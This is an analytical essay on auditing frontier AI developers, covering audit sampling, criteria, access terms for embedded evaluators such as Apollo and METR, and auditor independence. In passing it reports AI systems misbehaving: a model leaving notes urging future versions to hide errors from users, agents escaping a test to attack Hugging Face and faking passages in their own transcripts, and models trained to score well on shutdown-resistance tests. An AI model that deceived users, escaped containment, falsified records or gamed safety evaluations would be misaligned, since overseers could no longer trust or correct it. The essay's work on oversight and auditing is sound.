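If 5% of all the releases had lacked approval, each random pick would have had a 95% chance of showing a proper one. The chance of 59 proper approvals in a row would have been

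0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

A higher rate of missed approvals would have made the chance even lower. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the developer missed fewer than 5% of approvals. The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly pass the developer less than one time in 20 if the true rate were 5% or more.

The auditor needs at least 59 records to support this conclusion, because with 58 there is a 5.1% chance of finding no missed approvals even if the true rate is 5%. More generally, the auditor needs a sample size *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the highest tolerable rate of missed approvals. A US housing department guide, HUD (2011), also allows no exceptions in the sample. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, it specifies 48 items, slightly more than the 45 that the formula gives with 0.10 in place of 0.05.

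A single missed approval changes the result considerably. The table's figures for 125 and 300 records come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, and those for 59 come from the same kind of calculation.

| Records in the sample | Upper limit if no approval is missing | Upper limit if one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
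| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The calculation works only if the auditor samples from a complete list. A release that nobody approved may not appear in the approval files, so a sample from those files could show no missing approvals. The auditor should instead start from server logs that show every release and look for each one's approval.

Even if an auditor correctly concludes that fewer than 5% of 2,000 releases lacked approval, as many as 99 could have lacked it. These might include the most dangerous releases if staff skip the procedure when they are in a hurry. An auditor should therefore check every high-risk release and sample only the rest. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, so examining all of them would be practical.

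The result also covers only the procedure and does not show whether the model is safe. All 59 approvals could carry the right signature even if the approver never read the test results. Even if the approver read them carefully, the tests may have missed a danger.

Testing whether a control works can require a much larger sample. The invented developer now expects 36 attempts a year to act outside the agent's scope and tolerates 0.05 escapes a year, so its filter and monitor together can let through at most 1 attempt in 720. To support that rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 2,160 independent test attempts without a single escape. These attempts would also have to resemble the ones the agent makes in practice.

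### Full compliance and little safety

The hardest problem for an auditor may be the criteria, because auditing developers against their own promises can give the public a clean report on the more dangerous company. Suppose one developer promises to monitor its agents "as appropriate" and then switches its monitor off for a month. Its auditor finds no breach. Another developer promises to monitor every run and review every alert within an hour. It monitors every run but reviews 4% of alerts late, so its auditor reports noncompliance.

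Some developers' frameworks contain tentative or optional commitments. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative", and a clause under which Anthropic "may" consult outside experts before a final decision. They warn that reviewing such commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

Even a clear commitment may not cover the danger. OpenAI's main rule required safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability. A reviewer checking compliance with that rule in July 2026 might well have concluded that the company's unmonitored test of a research model did not breach it.

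Accounting practice offers a partial remedy for vague commitments. The standard published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants requires the criteria an auditor uses to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably similar results, and vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. If only some of a framework's commitments are clear enough, the auditor can limit the engagement to those, but may need to state in the report that it does not cover the rest. Homewood and colleagues also propose that reviewers list the commitments that need more precise wording, which might be the most useful part of a first review.

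Someone then has to make the vague commitments specific. If the developer does this alone, it can choose criteria that it already meets. The people who will rely on the report should help choose the criteria, and the developer should publish them before the review begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors set their own measures and judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

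Lawmakers could also set the criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require an independent organisation to determine whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This would be an adequacy review, which a developer could fail even if it kept every promise in its framework. The result would depend heavily on how the law or the auditor defined "acceptable".

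Outside criteria do not guarantee a sound conclusion either. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that government-certified credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to packages of bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis. He blames this mainly on competition for clients. But generous ratings would also have been harder to defend if outsiders could have checked the risk themselves, and nobody can yet reliably check the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI.

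Standards for the company's management are more practical for now. An auditor can already check whether a developer has one accountable executive, reviews changes before they take effect and corrects controls that fail. ICAO's twelve elements are a starting point, although somebody would have to adapt them and define what meeting each one requires. A developer could meet all twelve and still release a dangerous model, but it could no longer pass an audit just by promising very little.

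## What access an external auditor needs

To find out whether a developer reviews changes before they take effect, an auditor has to see the records of those reviews, and the developer decides who sees them. The developer also controls access to nearly all the other evidence in an AI audit. Anyone who relies on the audit report therefore needs to know what evidence the auditor saw, who selected it and what the developer removed from the report before publication.

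### The evidence each conclusion needs

This table lists conclusions that an auditor might reach about the hypothetical developer and its coding agent.

| Conclusion | What the auditor has to see | What the auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its permissions in tests | The model with its safeguards on and off, and checkpoints from its training | Bad behaviour that later training only hid |
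| Training did not reward the agent for breaking rules | Training data, reward rules and logs of training runs | Rewards for cheating on a task |
| The monitor worked from January to June | Monitoring records and settings, taken from the servers | Weeks when the monitor was off |
| The right people approved each release after reading the evidence | Minutes of decisions, approval records and internal messages | Approvals that everyone involved treated as a formality |
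| Managers act on warnings | Interviews without the employer present | Warnings that nobody wrote down |

An auditor of the safety management system can do very little without access to the developer's logs and staff, but may never need to run the model. An evaluator who tests the model does need to run it, and has less need for logs and staff.

A developer may train a model to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, argues that an outsider can establish whether a good score is due to such training only with access to material such as training data and evaluation logs.

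Minutes and internal messages are most useful together, because people write minutes knowing that others will read them. For example, the minutes of a release meeting might record that the team "considered the test results", while messages from that morning show that the results had not arrived. An auditor who saw only the minutes would conclude that the control had worked. Internal messages also contain private and legal matters, so the auditor could search them for agreed dates and people instead of reading everything, but the auditor should choose the search terms.

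An employee interviewed with their manager in the room will probably describe the procedure as written. Who chooses the interviewees also matters. Suppose 15 of the hypothetical developer's 300 engineers know that a team switches the monitor off during long tests. If the developer picks the interviewees, it could leave out all 15. If the auditor picks 20 engineers at random, the chance of including at least one of the 15 is about 65%, and with 40 it is about 89%.

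### From finished models to company records

Until recently, outsiders mostly saw models that were close to release. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of models.

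For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The developers also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, but they decided which of this information METR could publish.

In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer for a period with access to internal material. METR and Redwood Research each tried this with one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documentation, spoke to some technical staff and found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities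 that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The exact access depends on the assessment.

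| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies models that covertly pursue their own goals | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitors, is planned | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records, all for that one run | OpenAI promises reports from the first phase; METR's exact rights are unclear |
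| Transluce, an AI research nonprofit | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training | Those evaluations; further access is unclear | As for METR |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with Goodfire's own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

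The public accounts of the pilot seem to give a duration only for Apollo and no payment terms for any of the four. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments, though it accepts free use of the developer's models.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main readers will be the people whose models it examines, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as independent assurance. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but its findings will not cover other runs.

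Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
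4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, finding no attempts in the logs would prove very little.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. To find out whether training had encouraged this, an assessor would need records of what OpenAI rewarded. Apollo will get relevant code and datasets; the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and available reasoning; and the ability to query checkpoints.

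Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

### Redactions and attestations

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

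The ban on removing unfavourable findings is valuable but hard to enforce. A record of a model misbehaving in training is likely to be both embarrassing and confidential, and OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality as its reason for removing it. Readers may then see Apollo's conclusion without the evidence for it, and have to trust Apollo's judgment.

Information from conversations with employees has an extra restriction. Apollo may publish it only if Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could confirm this from the logs and publish it, or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines and the logs are unavailable, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but may not publish what the engineer said.

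Asking for attestation is reasonable because an engineer can be wrong, and a company that formally confirms a fact takes responsibility for it. Accountants also ask managers for written statements, but they use these as additional evidence, and a manager's refusal does not stop them from reporting what they learned elsewhere. Under Apollo's terms, however, attestation gives OpenAI a veto over the details of problems that nobody recorded. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and which of the four claims each concerned.

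### How this compares with "employee-level" access

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

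Apollo can propose people to interview, but OpenAI selects the approved staff. If an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is probably the most damaging restriction, because an employee with a serious concern would have to let OpenAI know before talking to Apollo, only weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of the three say the company cited their contact with outside evaluators.

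OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting company statements about things they learned informally.

In September, NPR reported that outside evaluators faced an imbalance of power because there were no uniform rules. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less in November than Altman had pledged two months earlier.

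"Employee-level" is also a vague standard. Many employees of a large developer cannot see unreleased checkpoints or training data, so Apollo's access is deeper than theirs in some respects. It is much narrower in others, since most employees can ask a colleague a question without the company's approval. Altman's pledge would have been easier to judge if he had named the systems and people that evaluators could reach.

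Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to act, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary document six companies signed in September. He reads this as an apparent retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to wider access. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step and has asked for access equal to an employee's.

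### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's earlier promise to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. In October, Anthropic announced such access for METR's staff.

Under the October rules, an Anthropic employee may discuss anything with METR that is not on a list of exceptions, whereas Apollo may examine only what its agreement with OpenAI includes. The difference matters most for problems that nobody foresaw when writing the terms. For example, if an assessor noticed agents in an unrelated project exchanging messages, the assessor could ask the project's engineers about it under Anthropic's rule, but under Apollo's terms the question might fall outside the agreed claims. Anthropic's rule could still allow much less than it appears to if the exceptions are long or vague.

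In early November, weeks after Anthropic's arrangement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful models by itself.

Before the pledge, METR had also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, it considered a staff survey in the report weak evidence because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material METR received included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

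An outsider can reach an unfavourable conclusion mainly from documents and written answers. These are often enough to judge whether an argument follows from its evidence. To check whether the evidence is true, the outsider also needs records that the company did not write for the review.

### METR's terms for its August investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

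METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR's report therefore contains very little about OpenAI's SMS, though it explains a good deal about what the agents did.

The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

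The most useful lesson is that evidence selected by the developer can be incomplete. METR first received about 285 transcripts, or records of single agent runs, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search method can miss agents that knew about the intrusion but did not join it. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. To estimate how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. METR substantially expanded and revised its report.

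Original records can also be unreliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained small passages that the agents had faked. Some of an auditor's evidence about an AI agent should come from systems that the agent could not change.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. But METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

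METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. This shows that a developer can influence a report without redacting anything, because it can refuse access next time.

OpenAI's terms for the three assessments differ most in what the outsiders may disclose:

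| | Monitoring trial, July to August | Hugging Face investigation, August | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Two | Three | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Six days on site | Four months |
| Public result | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | A detailed report | Two reports |
| What OpenAI may redact | Sensitive information | Almost any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
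| Can outsiders disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, through a general statement and agreed wording | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

The terms for publication have improved within a few months, but OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily and could offer worse ones for its next assessment.

### The security costs

Developers have good reasons to limit access. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a METR researcher who learned one company's training method could unintentionally influence the other's work. An evaluator can reduce this risk by assigning different people to each developer and making them wait before they switch from one developer to another.

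The leak risk that outside auditors add depends on how many people already have access to the material. Suppose 1,000 employees can read a developer's monitoring records and 20 can copy its model weights. Giving six auditors both kinds of access would enlarge the first group by 0.6% and the second by 30%. If everyone is equally likely to leak, security is a weak reason to withhold the records but a strong reason to withhold the weights.

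Testing with an outside firm carries a different risk, because the model itself can cause harm. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to misconfigurations at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a vendor's account, explains that evaluators sometimes reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the test environment has to contain it. The outside firm's environment was supposed to prevent unrestricted access to the outside world. Anthropic said it had been wrong to rely so heavily on that environment as its only layer of containment.

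Both companies contribute to a failure like this. The firm has to configure its environment correctly, but a developer that lends out a model with reduced safeguards should add its own barrier and check that the environment and the barrier both work before the test. Testing in-house would not remove the danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself.

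Reading records and running a dangerous model should have separate security rules, because an auditor who reads logs on the developer's computer cannot release a model by mistake. For the monitoring trial, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and had an escort on site. These precautions are sensible for code and logs, but an escort in an interview would protect fewer secrets and make employees less candid. A clear list of topics that employees may not discuss would protect the same secrets without an escort in the room.

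Some security measures also destroy evidence or make it inaccessible. Locking away the model involved in the Hugging Face breach probably made another incident less likely, but METR then could not test how the model behaved under other conditions. A developer could keep such a model in an environment with no outside connection and let investigators run it there under supervision.

### Reading a statement of access

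An evaluator does not have to give a conclusion at all. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and declined to give any formal assessment. When an auditor does reach a conclusion, the report should describe the access behind it in enough detail to answer these questions:

| Question | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Which models, teams and dates did the auditor examine? | The auditor saw only released products, or one training run |
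| Who chose the questions? | The developer excluded its safeguards or its planned fixes |
| Who selected the records? | The developer supplied them and nobody tested whether they were complete |
| Could the auditor run the models? | The auditor relied on the developer's own test results |
| Did the auditor see minutes and internal messages? | The auditor saw only policies and final approvals |
| Who chose the interviewees, and who was in the room? | The developer approved each person or sent an escort |
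| Could other employees approach the auditor privately? | The auditor had to tell the developer first |
| What did the developer withhold, and why? | The report gives no list of refused requests |
| What did the developer redact? | The auditor could not disclose redactions or their effect |
| Did any findings need the developer's attestation? | The report does not give the number of refusals |
| Did the auditor check the fixes? | The report repeats the developer's word that it has fixed the problem |

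## Who appoints, pays and oversees the auditor

Under most existing and proposed arrangements, the developer chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm again. This can give even an auditor with full access to the developer's records a reason to be lenient.

### How the client's choice affects the report

Suppose the hypothetical developer pays a firm $1 million a year to audit its SMS and $3 million a year for advice on computer security. The auditor finds that the coding agent's monitor was off for nine days in March, though no harm resulted. A manager argues that the gap was too short to be material. If the partner in charge of the audit disagrees, her firm could lose $4 million a year. She may honestly find the manager's argument reasonable, so the report can be too favourable without anybody lying.

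The developer can also influence the result by interviewing several firms and hiring the most accommodating one, or by offering jobs to the auditor's staff during the audit.

Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the pressure on an auditor. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its access to non-public models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

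Developers also control how long outsiders have to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". An evaluator that refuses those terms loses access to the model, and the developer can ask someone else.

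Business ties are harder to judge. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot hold its shares or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic decides who meets that condition, and it is unclear whether a firm with such a business relationship does.

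### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. For 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to a memo of the meeting, the fees could one day reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

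*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) concludes from the case that financial dependence undermines oversight, and cites research in which auditors' incentives biased findings in management's favour. But the evidence is mixed. Mark DeFond and colleagues found in 2002 that auditors who earned high consulting fees were no less likely than others to warn that a struggling client might fail.

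One explanation is that a firm with many clients has a reputation to protect. Clients abandoned Andersen, Enron's auditor, after Enron collapsed. Scholl doubts that the threat of losing clients still works, because governments do not want to lose another of the few large firms left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, and they faced more competition for each job. Before 2008, banks paid agencies to rate the packages of home loans they sold to investors. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from structured products like these rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. It also found that 83% of the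 mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

The rating agencies are probably a closer precedent for AI than Enron's auditor, because a favourable opinion on catastrophic AI risk would be a forecast, as a credit rating was. The agencies were forecasting rare losses, and the penalty for a bad rating came years later. Enron's auditor could compare the accounts with contracts and bank statements.

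AI auditors also depend more on each client than Andersen did. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers and has six equally large clients would lose 17% of its income if one left.

### Seven remedies

The proposed remedies change different parts of the relationship:

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | A precedent or pilot |
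|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The AI Safety Fund, for research |
| Appointment by a regulator | The regulator, or a lottery | Developers, through a levy | A trial of pollution audits in India |
| Rotation and cooling-off | The developer, within time limits | The developer | Audits of listed companies |
| Public inspection of auditors | The developer | The developer | The US accounting oversight board |
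| State auditors | The state | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Bank supervision |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Connecticut's pilot |
| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Boiler inspection in nineteenth-century Germany |

Three of the seven let the developer both choose and pay the auditor, so they need another way to limit the conflict of interest this creates.

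### Pooled funds and appointment by a regulator

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. When they wrote, in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have owed about $10 million to $50 million. They compare these amounts with the average audit fees of large listed US companies.

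The sum looks ample. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at its second level costs $1 million or more, so the smallest contribution would pay for up to ten such audits. Contributions would also grow with development, while philanthropic donations are unpredictable.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the fund's first money and an independent nonprofit to run it. Relying on developers' money is a weakness because a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing, and the people running the fund would know this when they chose the next assessor. A levy set by law would solve the problem, but a legislature would have to pass it.

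A regulator could also appoint the auditors itself. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

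The trial shows that better incentives can change auditors' reports and their clients' behaviour. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the random assignment. In AI, there are fewer things a second team can measure as directly as smoke. A regulator could repeat a check on whether a monitor was on, but not a judgment that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer.

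Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers improve their methods. The regulator could keep some competition by giving more work to auditors who had done well on repeat checks, without letting developers reward leniency. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors for each job, which is a greater practical difficulty.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

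Rotation rules limit how long the same auditor can work for a client. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years, and the EU generally requires a new firm after ten. Koivula and Tlaie want similar limits for assessors who work with a single AI company. A new auditor has less reason to defend earlier conclusions and may notice things the previous one had stopped questioning.

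A new auditor also knows less than the one it replaces. Learning how a developer trains, monitors and releases its models could take months, and the models change in the meantime. Rotation can quickly reduce the number of eligible firms too. Suppose four firms can audit the hypothetical developer, but one has reached its time limit, one advises the developer on security, and one helps sell its products. The remaining firm can charge a high price because it has no competitors.

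A short appointment can also weaken an auditor, since the client can replace it after one critical report. A fixed term of perhaps four years, which the developer could end early only with a regulator's consent, would protect the auditor during the term and still bring in a new one afterwards.

Cooling-off rules apply to people who move between auditing and working for a developer. An auditor who hopes to join a developer soon may not want to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often cannot sell such shares for some time.

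An earlier version of California's bill AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final version only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept one while they are taking part in the audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client days later, unless the general rule against interests that impair independence prevented it.

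The case for leniency is that many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working at a developer. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would keep out some of the most competent candidates. Requiring candidates to sell their shares and not to audit their former teams would exclude fewer of them.

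### Who inspects the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the firms with the most clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some past audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Levies on listed companies and brokers pay for the board, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects.

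Inspection makes leniency risky for auditors, even when the client pays them. In 2024, inspectors judged that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion in 39% of the financial audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose many audits for review because those audits look risky, so the average audit is probably better. But if auditors with detailed standards and decades of practice fail this often, the first AI audits will probably fail at least as often, and those failures would go unnoticed without inspectors.

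Inspectors also have conflicts of interest. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after staff used stolen information about which audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, would inspect. KPMG had hired people from the board, and some had brought such information with them. So inspectors too need cooling-off rules, which limit how soon they can go to work for a firm they inspected.

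In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) discusses the White House's agreement with AI companies and asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm could gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because no US body inspects AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accountants.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. The bill's digest describes investigations of alleged violations but no routine inspection of past audits.

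The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The PCAOB's budget is hundreds of millions of dollars. There are far fewer AI auditors to inspect, but a small agency would have trouble hiring people who could tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one.

### State auditors

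A government could instead send its own staff. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The access is similar, but a bank does not choose its inspectors or invite them in. Anthropic chose METR and is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the top one.

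State auditors don't depend on the developer for business, and the law can give them the power to demand records and impose penalties. They may also be the only auditors a government trusts with secret intelligence on attackers.

Government auditors have two weaknesses. The first is capacity. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so, and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. The second is political, because a government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors may not want its auditors to delay those companies.

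Public supervisors can also come to depend on the companies they supervise. In 2007, the US mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved to a different federal agency, whose funding came from fees on the lenders it oversaw. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. A state auditor is therefore independent only if the developer cannot choose among several auditors and the auditor's budget does not fall when a developer leaves.

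### Licensed private verifiers

The state would decide what level of safety it wants and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

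Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. A private verifier can pay staff more and hire faster than an agency, and can revise its tests every month. It also has a commercial reason to find a cheaper or more accurate method before its rivals do.

LawAI and Scholl object that the developer is the verifier's customer. A verifier can compete by being more accurate, but it can also compete by being quicker, cheaper and easier to satisfy, which benefits the developer more directly. Hospitals or banks that buy the model might demand a strict verifier, as the buyer of a building wants a strict fire code. Scholl answers that some buyers would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe, so they might see minimal compliance as a sign that the developer puts product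 features first.

The state can threaten to withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it first has to detect the leniency. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier together have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a lenient verifier have a 2% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% for the first group and 82% for the second, so a state that waited for one would most likely see none in either group during that time. To detect leniency sooner, it would have to repeat a sample of each verifier's work, as in Gujarat, which requires much of the expertise that licensing was meant to make unnecessary.

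In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. Virginia is studying the idea.

### Insurers

Private inspection has worked well when the inspector also paid for the damage. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV. TÜV companies now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

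LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own capital, so it would want a strict assessor. The insurer could also charge a careful developer a lower premium, which an auditor cannot do.

This works best for moderate harms. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, but the worst accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year.

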